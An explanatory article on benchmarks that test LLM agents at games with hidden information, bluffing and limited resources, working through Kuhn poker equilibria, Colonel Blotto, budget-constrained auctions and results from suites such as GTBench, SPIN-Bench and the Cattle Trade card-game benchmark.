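# Game benchmarks for LLM agents: testing bluffing, hidden information and limited resources

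## Hidden information, bluffing and limited resources in games

A game benchmark scores a large language model (LLM) on how well it plays a game against other players. Many recent benchmarks use games in which each player lacks some important information, such as poker, sealed-bid auctions, or party games like Mafia, where a secret minority lies and the majority tries to identify its members. Players have different goals and limited money, chips or troops. To do well, a model has to bluff, judge whether others are bluffing, and save resources for later turns.

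*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) presents a benchmark for bluffing, hidden information and limited resources, based on a card game of auctions and secret offers that lasts 50 to 60 turns. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, to which 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games. The games are of interest mainly for the skills they test. Müller and Müller name negotiation, procurement and portfolio management as settings that call for the same skills in combination.

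### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot shuffle a deck or hide a card from itself, so an ordinary program, the game engine, has to run the game. The MindGames competition used TextArena, a collection of text-only games, where a match goes roughly like this:

1. The engine sets up the game and stores its full state, including everything that some players may not see.
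2. It writes out, as text, what the player to move is allowed to know, and sends that text to the model.
3. The model replies with text that contains a move.
4. The engine finds the move in the reply, applies it to the stored state and turns to the next player. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the game is over.
5. The engine pays out, for example 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. Players receive no reward before the end.

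An LLM agent is a language model working inside this loop. *MEMO* (2026), a paper on tuning the memory and context of game-playing agents, reproduces a prompt that its agents receive in a three-card poker game. The prompt contains the rules, the agent's position (Player 0) and card (the Queen), Player 1's bet, and the two legal replies, fold and call. It does not include Player 1's card.

Benchmarks differ a good deal in their harness, the software that connects the game engine to the model. In Cattle Trade, the model must reply in a fixed data format and name the exact money cards it puts into a secret offer, so it composes its own bluffs. The harness also gives each model a scratchpad, which the model updates every turn. The AI company Softmax runs a poker ladder, OS Poker, where Claude makes the decisions for every seat and entrants supply only the prompt, so the ladder ranks prompts.

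*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) sorts the facts of hidden-information games into public information (the rules and past moves), an agent's private information (its own card), and hidden variables the agent must infer (the other players' cards, or who the liar is). To play well, the agent needs a belief about the hidden variables, meaning a probability for each possibility, and must update it whenever somebody acts.

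### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

Chess is a game of perfect information, because both players see the whole position. In a game of imperfect information, some facts that matter are hidden from some players. Koller and Pfeffer point out in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* that chess always has a "right" move, at least as good as any other, which a player could announce in advance without losing anything. In rock-paper-scissors, however, any fixed choice loses once the opponent learns of it.

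The solution is to be unpredictable. A strategy is a plan for every situation a player might face. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses moves at random with set probabilities, such as a third each for rock, paper and scissors. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Equilibrium is most useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's winnings always equal the other's losses. An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a player at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, even against an opponent who knows the strategy. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players, so there is no comparable standard of correct play for a four-player game such as Cattle Trade.

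Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) defines it as how much worse a strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each plays against its best response, the opponent strategy that does best against it. For example, someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The opponent wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 1/4 of a point per round. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly different measure, the average over players of how much each could gain by switching to a best response.

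Exact figures are practical only for small games, because calculating them requires finding the best response to a strategy across the whole game. Brown and Sandholm count 10¹⁶¹ decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and even Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at it, relied on approximations.

### Kuhn poker

A poker game with three cards is enough to show how bluffing works. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn made the game small enough to solve completely by hand. Each player puts one chip (the ante) into the pot and draws one card from a Jack, a Queen and a King. The third card stays face down. The first player either checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by adding a chip. After a check, the second player can also check, or can bet, in which case the first player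 must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Each player wins or loses two chips if someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts twelve situations in which a player may have to act, six for each side. Several of them are easy. Nobody should fold a King or call with a Jack. The first player should also check the Queen, because a bet would drive out the Jack and get a call from the King. Kuhn showed that the first player then has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, one for each number *a* between 0 and 1/3, while the second player has exactly one:

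- The first player bets the Jack with probability *a* and the King with probability 3*a*. With the Queen, the first player checks and calls a later bet with probability *a* + 1/3.
- The second player, after a check, bets every King and one Jack in three. After a bet, the second player calls with every King and with one Queen in three.

Betting the Jack is a bluff, since the Jack cannot win if the other player calls. Take the second player's seat, holding the Queen and facing a bet. The first player must have the Jack or the King, and before the bet the two were equally likely. The King bets three times as often, so the chance that this bet comes from a Jack is *a*/(*a* + 3*a*) = 1/4. The average results are:

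- Call: 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1
- Fold: −1 (the lost ante)

Calling and folding are equally good for a second player who holds the Queen, because the first player makes one bluff for every three honest bets. With more bluffs the second player should always call, and with fewer the second player should always fold. The second player's calls likewise make betting and checking equally good for a first player who holds the Jack. If the first player bets the Jack, a second player with the Queen folds two times in three and calls once, so the first player averages 0. A second player with the King always calls, and the first player loses 2. The overall average is −1, the same as the first player gets by checking the Jack and then folding.

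The value of the game is easiest to calculate at *a* = 0, where the first player never opens with a bet. Each of the six deals is equally likely.

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | Check, bet, fold | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Jack bets one time in three; Queen calls a third of those bets | +2/3 |
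| Queen | King | King bets; Queen calls one time in three | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Jack bets one time in three; King calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Both check | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, which averages to −1/18 chip per hand over the six deals. Every other permitted value of *a* gives the same average. Kuhn thought the first player's disadvantage plausibly came from having to act first.

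The best strategy depends on the stakes. Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes, and once the bet is at least twice the ante, there is an equilibrium in which nobody bluffs. A designer could therefore remove bluffing from a test by changing the bet size. The best strategy also depends on how the match is scored. In the *MEMO* prompt, the winner is whoever has the most chips after three rounds. An agent that is level going into the last round and holds the Queen against a bet is certain to lose the match if it folds, so it should call, even though calling and folding lose the same number of chips on average.

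### A mistake that only some opponents punish

Suppose the second player folds the Queen to every bet and otherwise plays the equilibrium. This doesn't lower the second player's average against an equilibrium opponent, because calling and folding with the Queen are equally good. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) show in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* that if either player is at equilibrium, the first player's average stays at −1/18 unless somebody makes a dominated move, meaning one that another option always equals or beats. Folding the Queen is not a dominated move, unlike calling a bet with the Jack.

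The best response to the folder is to bet every Jack and check every King. Compared with the table above, only two rows change. Jack against Queen goes from −1 to +1, because the Queen now folds, and Jack against King goes from −1 to −2. The total rises from −1/3 to +2/3, and the first player's average rises from −1/18 to +1/9. The folding habit therefore costs its owner 1/6 chip per hand, which is its exploitability. (The convention that averages over players would put it at 1/12, if the folder's partner in the calculation is an equilibrium first player.)

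The next table gives the second player's average winnings, in chips per hand, for three ways of handling the Queen against three different opponents. The second player otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy.

| With the Queen, facing a bet | Equilibrium opponent | Opponent that bets every Jack, checks every King | Opponent that never bets a Jack, bets every King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | +1/18 | −1/9 | +1/9 |
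| Calls one time in three | +1/18 | +1/18 | +1/18 |
| Always calls | +1/18 | +7/18 | −1/18 |

A benchmark that used only the equilibrium opponent would give all three players the same score. The other two opponents would rank them in opposite orders, and each would put a badly exploitable player first. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* gives a similar reason for measuring exploitability, which is that scores against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that have found one opponent's quirks. OS Poker includes a scripted player at the exact equilibrium with *a* = 1/6 and another that is deliberately exploitable. For its smaller games, Softmax reports exact exploitability separately.

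An opponent that learns during the match could in principle find any such mistake, but that can take many hands. Hoehn and colleagues had a program estimate a fixed opponent's habits by watching its play. Even in three-card poker, the program took about 200 hands to come close to the maximum profit against one opponent, and generally longer against the others. A learning opponent may therefore never profit from the folded Queens in a short match.

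### What changes when resources run out

Each hand of Kuhn poker is independent of the others, but in many benchmark games players have a limited stock of money or troops, and using some now reduces their later choices. In Colonel Blotto, one of the MindGames games, players split a fixed number of troops across several battlefields, so sending more to one leaves fewer for the others.

Benoît and Krishna (1999), in *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders*, give a small example with limited money. A seller auctions two items one after the other, with open, rising bids. The first is worth 50 to every bidder and the second 40. The three bidders have budgets of 100, 80 and 20, and everyone knows all these figures. Without budget limits, each item would sell for its full worth and no bidder would profit.

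If the richest bidder buys the first item for 50, it makes no profit. The second bidder still has 80, enough to push the price of the second item to 40, which leaves no profit on that item either. The richest bidder does better by letting the second bidder win the first item at just under 50. The second bidder then has about 30 left, so the richest bidder gets the second item for just over 30, a profit of nearly 10.

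At a price *p* above 40, the richest bidder earns 50 − *p* by winning the first item, or *p* − 40 in the second auction by losing it. Losing is therefore better above 45, but the richest bidder should still keep bidding almost to 50, because every coin the rival pays for the first item comes off the price of the second. The rival stays in because dropping out would leave it nothing to gain from either item. These late bids look like bluffs, but they fool nobody because all the budgets are public. If the budgets were secret, the richest bidder would have to guess when to stop.

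Bidders in real auctions may also try to use up their rivals' money. Benoît and Krishna cite an account of the US radio-spectrum sales in which the phone company GTE's bidding team saw an advantage in bidding on less important licences so that rivals would have less to spend elsewhere. According to *Sequential Auctions with Budget-Constrained Bidders*, a bidder who looks ahead has reason both to save money for later rounds and to drive up the price so that a rival who wins has less left. Cattle Trade makes budgeting harder because its money comes in cards of fixed value and nobody gives change, so paying 60 with a 100 card costs 100.

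### Why fixed question sets cannot test this

Many LLM benchmarks ask a fixed list of questions and mark the replies against an answer key. This doesn't work for a decision such as whether to call with a Queen in poker, because the right choice depends on how often the other player bluffs.

Brown and Sandholm give an example in which a player cannot work out the best strategy from a full description of the current position alone. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. The first player can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If the first player plays on instead, the second player guesses how the coin landed, and the first player loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The second player's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time, which makes playing on worth the same to the first player on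 average as selling, whichever way the coin landed. If the two selling prices are swapped, the best strategy is to guess heads 75% of the time, even though the second player faces the same guess for the same stakes and the only change is to an option the first player has already turned down.

A question could describe a game situation and ask for the probability of playing each move, but this would test calculation, and models that calculate well may still play badly. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that some models worked out the correct strategy in a guessing game but then failed to carry it out. It argues that tests with correct answers should be supplemented with situations that call for a mixed strategy.

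Newer models also have trouble mixing their choices. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested three open-weight and three commercial models on a game with two options. One role should choose each option half the time, however large the prize on one of them. When that prize was largest, the models reasoned step by step and then chose the option with the prize in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. Foster also read 68 of the replies closely. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all those from Claude Haiku 5.5 in the opposing role, the model computed the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single choice anyway. None of the three commercial models is its maker's strongest, so the result may not hold for more capable models.

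Average choice rates can hide predictable play. When the game gave no reason to prefer either option, Gemma 4 picked the one the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, so an opponent who knew the prompt would have won every time. Because Foster had listed each option first equally often, Gemma 4 still chose each one 50 percent of the time overall, which looks like perfect equilibrium play.

Access to a random-number tool brought Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna close to equilibrium. The other four models did not always use the tool, or used it poorly. An opponent who studied half of their replies could earn roughly 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff against the rest.

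## Choosing a game for the ability to be tested

A game measures an ability only if players who lack it do worse, and many games that include bluffing or budgeting let a player do well without either. One way to choose is to go through these steps:

1. Name the ability as a decision. "Strategic reasoning" is too broad. "Betting a weak hand often enough that opponents sometimes have to call" is something a game can test.
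2. List what the game must force players to do. A bluffing test needs a hidden fact, a move that others read as evidence about it, and a price for doubting that evidence. A budgeting test needs a stock of money or troops that carries over from one decision to the next.
3. Check the number of players. Equilibrium play is a standard of correct play only in two-player zero-sum games.
4. Check the length. Short games are cheap to repeat, but saving for later only matters in a game that has a later.
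5. Decide whether players may talk. Talking makes room for lies and promises, but also makes it harder to tell good play from fluent language.
6. Choose the scoring. Paying for wins, points or final rank can each make a different move the best one.
7. Find out how much the models already know about the game.

Kuhn poker shows why the second step needs care. With *a* = 0, a model in the first seat can play perfectly without ever bluffing. But if the second player never bluffs, the first player can exploit this by folding the Queen to every bet and opening with a bet on every King, which raises the first player's average from −1/18 to +1/18 chip per hand. To measure bluffing, a designer should therefore look mainly at the second seat and use an opponent that exploits players who don't bluff.

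### What the main families of games test

| Family | Abilities it isolates | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Small poker games | Bluffing and calling at the right rate | Usually no saving between hands |
| Liar's Dice | Judging whether a claim is true, and when to make a false one | No money to manage |
| Colonel Blotto | Dividing a fixed total, being unpredictable, reading an opponent's habits | Nothing carries over between rounds |
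| Auctions | Bidding below an item's worth and, with a budget, saving for later items | Little room for persuasion |
| Negotiation | Working out what the other side wants and reaching a deal | Both sides can gain, so winning is a poor measure |
| Diplomacy | Making, keeping and breaking alliances | Hard to separate talking from planning |
| Long strategy games | Planning and adapting over hundreds of turns | Slow, expensive, and hard to diagnose |

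In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls a die, then players take turns making higher and higher claims about how many dice in total show a certain face, until someone challenges the last claim. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) counts 24,576 distinct situations in a version with six-sided dice, few enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In the board game Diplomacy, players exchange messages and then all give orders to their armies at the same time, so nobody has to keep a promise.

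### Colonel Blotto with 20 troops

In the version of Colonel Blotto in *MINDGAMES*, each player receives 20 troops per round and divides them among fields A, B and C without seeing the other's choice. The larger force takes a field, the player with more fields takes the round, and a match has nine rounds. These three allocations beat each other in a circle:

| Winner | Loser | Fields the winner takes |
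|---|---|---|
| (7, 7, 6) | (12, 4, 4) | B and C |
| (12, 4, 4) | (10, 10, 0) | A and C |
| (10, 10, 0) | (7, 7, 6) | A and B |

No other allocation is safe. An opponent who knew a player's allocation could leave that player's strongest field empty, beat the player by one troop on another field, and send the rest to the third. Against (7, 7, 6), for example, (0, 8, 12) wins B and C.

A player therefore has to randomize, but choosing at random among the three allocations in the table isn't enough, because (0, 11, 9) beats all of them. That allocation loses to (10, 0, 10). There are 231 ways to divide exactly 20 troops among three fields. Even with 10 troops there are 66, and *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* describes the resulting equilibria as complex.

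Nine rounds also let players learn each other's habits. Someone who has seen (7, 7, 6) three times in a row can try (10, 10, 0), though this makes their own next move easier to guess. As in Kuhn poker, the choice of opponent affects which skill is tested. An opponent with a fixed habit tests whether a model notices it, while one that studies past moves tests whether the model can stay unpredictable. Blotto does not test saving troops for later rounds, since every round starts with 20 new ones.

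Versions of Blotto differ in how they treat ties. In *Skill Issue* (2026), a field with equal forces is tied, while in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* it is awarded at random. Economists have used the game to model election campaigns and research races, according to *Not Yet* (2026), which also reports a Blotto tournament in which people did better than language models.

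### Early benchmarks, 2023 and 2024

A benchmark can test one ability with one small game, combine many games in a suite, or use one large game that needs several abilities at once. Most early benchmarks were suites.

*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ten games and marks which of five abilities (board strategy, bidding, collaboration, bluffing and mathematics) each one needs. It leaves out role-playing games such as Werewolf, where a model that reasons badly might still play adequately by using fluent language. GPT-4 and other models of the time played 50 matches per pairing against a search program that picks its moves by simulating many continuations. The models lost almost every match of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, but did about as well as the program in Kuhn poker, a sealed-bid auction and negotiation.

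This is weak evidence that the models were better at bluffing than at board games. The search program was close to perfect at the board games, but Duan and colleagues do not claim that it was close to perfect at the games with hidden information. Luck also matters more in those games. Over 50 matches between equal players, the standard error of the win rate is about 7 percentage points, so moderate differences in skill can easily go undetected.

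Another early suite, *LLMARENA*, used seven games, including Undercover, in which one of five players has a slightly different secret word from the others and tries not to be found out. The tested model took that role against four copies of GPT-3.5, because the designers expected that almost no model could beat four copies of GPT-4. If the opponents are too strong, every model scores near zero and the game can't be used to compare them.

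*GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) uses nine lesser-known board, card and party games. Without prompting to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 0.31 on average, worse than the 0.49 of a player that moved at random. With such prompting it scored 0.60. People scored 0.85, though they played few matches. GPT-4's poor overall rating came largely from very poor results in a few games. Costarelli and colleagues attribute it to Sea Battle, where GPT-4 scored 0.20, but their results also show a score of zero in the card game Air, Land, Sea. They concluded that their method of averaging gave too much weight to a single bad game, which is a risk for any suite.

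Two other benchmarks of the time each used a single game. *AvalonBench* (2023) tested models on Avalon, a game in which a hidden evil minority tries to sabotage the good majority. ChatGPT won 22.2 percent of its games on the good side against simple programs, compared with 38.2 percent for a program with fixed rules in the same role.

*ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses an invented game about a drought. Five copies of GPT-4, with different incomes and needs, bid for water in a sealed auction every day for 20 days. Each player started with 8 health points and lost 1 on the first day without water, 2 on the second day in a row, and so on, so a player who never won an auction would die on the fourth day. Players could survive skipping some auctions, which made timing important. When water was scarcest, the two players with the lowest incomes each survived only one run in ten. Ten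 human judges rated GPT-4 above their own play in long-term planning but below it in adapting to events. Since every player was GPT-4, the experiment could show how scarcity changes bidding but could not rank models.

All these results come from models that are now several generations old. In newer benchmarks, leading models beat people at some games and still lose to them at others.

### Newer suites

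*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,280 planning problems with board games, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model overall, solved 59 percent of the planning problems. Every model lost every game of Connect Four and chess against specialised programs. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. o1 averaged 16.4 of 25 points with two players and 14.2 with five, and Yao and colleagues report that no model reached the 25th percentile of scores from 54,977 games played by people.

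Yao and colleagues' Diplomacy results are the most useful for choosing between a suite and a single game. With four agents, o1 finished with 17 supply centres, the territories that count towards victory, when nobody could send messages, but only 10 when they could. GPT-4o went from 15 to 17. Yao and colleagues suggest that social interaction disrupted o1's planning. It may also just have become more cautious: with messages, o1 gave fewer orders, but the share of its attacks that succeeded rose from 44 to 83 percent, and its peaceful proposals outnumbered hostile ones by nine to one. On either explanation, separate tests of planning and talking would have missed the drop.

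*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) arranges 24 games in four levels: one-off choices between two players, repeated games, group dilemmas, and games with hidden information such as Kuhn poker. Eleven models and 50 people played with and without chat. Fixed rules scored behaviour from the moves and results, while Claude Opus 4.5 graded the players' stated reasoning and messages.

In Kuhn poker, GPT-5.1 scored 90 of 100 for behaviour and people scored 72. The gap between the best and worst models' behaviour scores grew from 11 points at the first level to 16 at the last, so the games with hidden information separated models better than the simple ones. DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale, a model built for long reasoning, averaged 94 for reasoning at the last level but only 58 for its messages, while people averaged 78 for reasoning and 85 for messages. Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and one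 of the tested models, which is a concern, although Xie and colleagues report that their main conclusions held when they changed the judge.

### One large game

In a large game, abilities have to work together, and the rules can decide which of them matters most. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a wargame in which two models command identical armies and see only part of the map. When players took turns and had unlimited time to think, Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its matches and ranked first of 14 models. When the game ran in real time, it won 21 percent and ranked 17th of 18. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a faster model that does not reason at length before it answers, rose from 11th in the turn-based mode to second in real time. The two modes had different sets of opponents, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Turn-based play is better for a designer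 who cares only about strategy, because a real-time game also measures how fast the provider's computers run the model.

Another problem with long games is that each one produces only a single winner after a great deal of play. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Civilization V, a computer game in which eight players build rival empires over hundreds of turns. The language model picks the overall strategy, such as which kind of victory to aim for, and the game's built-in program carries it out. To get more information from each game, Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate every player's chance of winning at each turn. They used these estimates to calculate Elo ratings, which express skill as a number based on results against other players.

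Seven language models, each in two harnesses, played 307 games. The built-in program, which volunteers have improved for more than a decade, had a rating of 1500. Four of the 14 combinations were level with it, the best at 1503, and none was reliably better overall. A version that chose technologies and policies at random still scored 1339 because the built-in program handled the details of play, so strategy can affect the rating only within a fairly narrow range. The experiment cost about $10,500 in model fees before discounts. One seat in one game cost about $52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 when the model read the full game report itself. Some ratings settled after 20 to 30 games, and others took 50 to 60.

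The main argument for small games, made by Xie and colleagues, is that when a model fails at a simple repeated game, researchers can tell whether it chose badly, misjudged the other player or communicated poorly. An open-ended environment mixes these causes together. Chen and colleagues object that suites of small games test adaptability without sustained competition. Both points are sound, and the choice depends on what is being tested. A single large game, such as Civilization or Cattle Trade, is better for finding out whether a model can use several abilities together, and a few small games alongside it can help to explain a poor result. Averaging all the scores into one number is the least informative option. Yao and colleagues, for example, left Diplomacy out of their average because few models could play it well.

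### Familiar games and new ones

Kuhn published his solution to Kuhn poker in 1950. It may appear many times in a model's training data, so a good score could come from memorization.

Costarelli and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding games with published strategy guides or online forums about how to play better. GPT-4 had still learned the rules of the games they chose, and they could not tell whether its training data also included strategy advice. They proposed checking this by putting a strategy guide in the prompt and measuring how much it helps. A guide should help much more with an unfamiliar game than with one whose strategy the model has already learned. The check could fail for a weak model, which might be unable to use the guide. They also asked developers to keep the benchmark's games out of future training data.

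Mao and colleagues invented their drought game partly to avoid the same problem. Xie and colleagues chose classic games because these have known solutions and decades of data on how people play. A new game has neither, so its designer has to create a standard of good play.

A compromise is to alter a known game. If field A in Colonel Blotto counts double, (7, 7, 6) no longer beats (12, 4, 4), because the two fields it wins are together worth the same as the one it loses. A model that relies on remembered advice about balanced allocations would do worse in the altered game, while a model that works out its moves should cope with both versions. *Skill Issue* changes only the wording, by translating game prompts into languages such as Malay and Hebrew. The best strategy stays the same, so any difference in play comes from the language.

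### More than two players

Adding players can require new rules. *Reinforcement Learning Agents in Colonel Blotto* (2022) had to specify what happens when several players tie for a field or for the whole game. In its version, a field goes to whoever has the most troops there, and nobody scores if the leaders tie. Suppose one player chooses (7, 7, 6) and another chooses (10, 10, 0). With only these two players, the second would win two fields to one. If a third player makes the odd choice of sending all 20 troops to field A, each player takes one field and the second player's win becomes a three-way draw.

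In some games, a player who cannot win can still decide who does. Suppose Ana has 10 points, Ben has 9 and Cleo has 2, with one item worth 3 points left to auction. Cleo has the most money and Ana the least. If Cleo buys the item, Ana wins with 10 points. If Cleo doesn't bid, Ben buys it and wins with 12. Cleo loses either way, so a benchmark that rewards only winning gives Cleo no reason to prefer either outcome, and the result is weak evidence of whether Ana or Ben played better. Rewarding points would give Cleo a reason to buy the item, but rewarding final rank would not, because Cleo comes last in both cases.

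Chen and colleagues note that in Civilization, players can also work together against an early leader, and a player who races openly towards one kind of victory can attract attacks. In 146 of the 551 games they used for their estimates, the winner was not the player with the strongest position over the game as a whole. A model's results also depend on who else is playing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 aimed for a science victory in nearly 90 percent of its games in both harnesses, and when the two versions played in the same game, they reduced each other's chances.

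## Cattle Trade: bluffing, bidding and limited money in one game

Müller and Müller based Cattle Trade, their four-player benchmark, on Kuhhandel, a Ravensburger card game for three to five players. The rules are short, but they interact in ways that make good play hard to define, so it is also hard to say which habits in the game records are mistakes.

### The rules

The deck has 40 animal cards, four of each of ten animals. Only a complete set of four scores: 10 points for chickens, 40 for geese, 90 for cats, 160 for dogs, 250 for sheep, 350 for goats, 500 for donkeys, 650 for pigs, 800 for cows and 1,000 for horses. In Ravensburger's rules, each player starts with 90 coins (four 10s and a 50) and two worthless money cards for bluffing. In the benchmark, players can see which animals the others own and how many money cards they hold, but not the value of those cards.

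On each turn, a player starts either an auction or a trade. An auction goes like this:

1. The player turns over the top card of the deck and becomes the auctioneer.
2. The other players bid in rounds, all at the same time. A new bid must beat the highest one so far by at least 10 coins.
3. Bidding ends when everyone passes in the same round, including the player who already has the highest bid.
4. The auctioneer either sells the card to the highest bidder or keeps it by paying that bidder the same amount.

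If nobody bids in the first two rounds, the auctioneer gets the card for free. A player who bids more than they own has to show everyone their money, and the auction starts again. A player who overbids twice in one auction is out of that auction.

In a trade, the player challenges an opponent who owns at least one of the same animal and puts money cards face down as an offer. The opponent sees how many cards there are but not their values, and can either take the money unseen and hand over the animal or counter with a face-down offer. After a counteroffer, the two players swap offers and keep the money they receive. Whoever offered more wins the other's animal, and the loser keeps the larger offer. If both players own two of the animal, they trade for two cards instead of one. A tie goes to the challenger in Ravensburger's rules, while in Cattle Trade the players make new offers and the challenger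 wins after three ties.

Auctions and trades only move money between players. New money comes from the donkeys. When a player turns one over, everybody receives 50 coins for the first, 100 for the second, 200 for the third and 500 for the fourth. With four players, there are 360 coins at the start, 560 after the first donkey and 3,760 after the last. A player with 200 coins has more than a third of all the money after the first donkey, but only about a twentieth after the fourth. It is a mistake to save too early or to have nothing left for the end. Under Ravensburger's rules, players must keep trading once the deck is empty until every set is complete, and leftover money is then worth nothing.

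### Why cheap sets matter

A player's score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets. Horses and cows, the two most valuable sets, are worth 1,800 together and score 1,800 × 2 = 3,600. Pigs, goats and sheep are worth 1,250 together but score 1,250 × 3 = 3,750. In Ravensburger's example, a player with five mostly low-value sets worth 1,160 scores 5,800 and beats a player whose three sets, including the horses, score 4,170.

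A player who has *n* sets worth *S* in total gains *S* + (*n* + 1)*v* points from another set worth *v*. A set of chickens, which has a printed value of 10, adds 1,800 + 3 × 10 = 1,830 points for the owner of the horses and cows but only 10 for a player with no sets. Players therefore have to work out what a card is worth to each opponent as well as to themselves, and these values change every time somebody completes a set.

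Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, used this rule in one game. It completed its fourth set by paying far more than the set's printed value and gained about 1,800 points.

### When a bluff pays in a trade

The simplest bluff is an offer that contains only worthless cards. Suppose the contested card is worth *V* coins to both players, and an opponent who counters puts down *c* coins. If the opponent accepts, the challenger gains *V* for nothing. If the opponent counters, the challenger loses a card worth *V* but receives the *c* coins. When the opponent accepts with probability *p*, the challenger's average result is

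*pV* + (1 − *p*)(*c* − *V*).

This is zero when *p* = (*V* − *c*)/(2*V* − *c*). For a card worth 200 and a counter-offer of 50, *p* is 150/350, or about 43 percent.

A bluff that breaks even may still be worse than a real offer. An offer of 60 coins beats a counter-offer of 50, so it always wins the card. The challenger pays the 60 coins but receives the opponent's 50 if the opponent counters. The table shows the challenger's average gain in coins.

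| How often the opponent accepts | Offer of 0 | Offer of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −150 | +190 |
| 26% | −59 | +177 |
| 43% | 0 | +169 |
| 51% | +29 | +165 |
| 85% | +148 | +148 |

The bluff saves 60 coins every time, but it costs 400 coins whenever the opponent counters, because the challenger loses a card worth 200 instead of winning one. Bluffing is therefore better only if the opponent counters less than 15 percent of the time. It becomes more attractive when a real offer would have to be large. If the opponent's counter-offers were 300 coins, the challenger would need to offer 310, and bluffing would be better if the opponent countered less than 77.5 percent of the time. Bluffing can also suit a player who has no money for a real offer.

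The opponent should rarely accept a trade offer. It receives the challenger's money whether it accepts or counters, so a counter-offer of 10 coins risks only 10 coins. Against a bluff, that counter-offer wins a card worth 200 and lets the opponent keep its own card, also worth 200. Countering is therefore worthwhile if more than 10/400, or 2.5 percent, of offers are bluffs. In the recorded games, every player bluffed in at least 7 percent of its trade offers, but the language models accepted between 26 and 51 percent of the offers they received. A simple program that never accepted came second overall.

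Accepting can still make sense for a low-value card. If only 7 percent of offers are bluffs, a 10-coin counter-offer pays off only when the card is worth more than about 71 coins. The two players may also value the card differently. A challenger with three horses completes a set with a fourth, while the opponent may have little use for a single horse. Since everyone can see the animals, the opponent also knows how much the challenger wants the card.

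A zero offer carries no risk against an opponent who has no money, because the opponent cannot beat it and the challenger wins after three ties. Gemini 3 Flash made zero offers against opponents who had run out of money, and offered more than 500 coins for valuable animals against rich opponents. In one game, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an older and smaller Google model, spent all its money and then challenged an opponent for a goose, which the opponent could win with 10 coins.

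Much of the hidden information in Cattle Trade is a test of bookkeeping, because players have to keep count to tell who has run out of money. The starting money, donkey payouts and auction prices are public, so a careful player knows almost exactly how much everyone has until the first secret trade. After a trade with a counter-offer, only the two players involved know how much money moved. The prompt gives a language model only the last ten or so events, so it has to keep any running totals in its notes, which are limited to about 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

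### Bluffing in an auction

The auctioneer's right to buy creates another kind of bluff. Keeping a card means paying the highest bid instead of receiving it, so the auctioneer should keep the card only if it is worth more than twice that bid. Suppose the auctioneer owns three pigs, turns over the fourth and values it at 400 coins. The auctioneer will keep it at any price below 200. A rival with no use for pigs can bid 190 and expect to receive 190 coins. If the rival has overestimated how much the auctioneer wants the card, the rival must pay 190 for a pig but stops the auctioneer from completing the set.

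A player who really wants a card also has a reason to bid high. If the card is worth 100 to the auctioneer, the auctioneer will keep it when the highest bid is 30 but sell it at 60. So the highest bidder may be right to raise their own bid from 30 to 60 even if nobody else is bidding. This matters because one of the benchmark's main measures counts such raises.

### Players and prompts

Müller and Müller tested seven low-cost language models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from Google, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, and DeepSeek v3.2. They ran the models at low reasoning effort, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The models played against each other and against three code agents, short hand-written programs that follow fixed rules. TrackerAgent counts cards, SetRaceAgent focuses on completing sets, and EconomyAgent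 budgets cautiously.

Every model received the same prompt, which contained the rules and two instructions: to win, and to play optimally to maximize its expected score. These goals can conflict, since a player far behind near the end may need a risky trade to win, even if that trade lowers its expected score.

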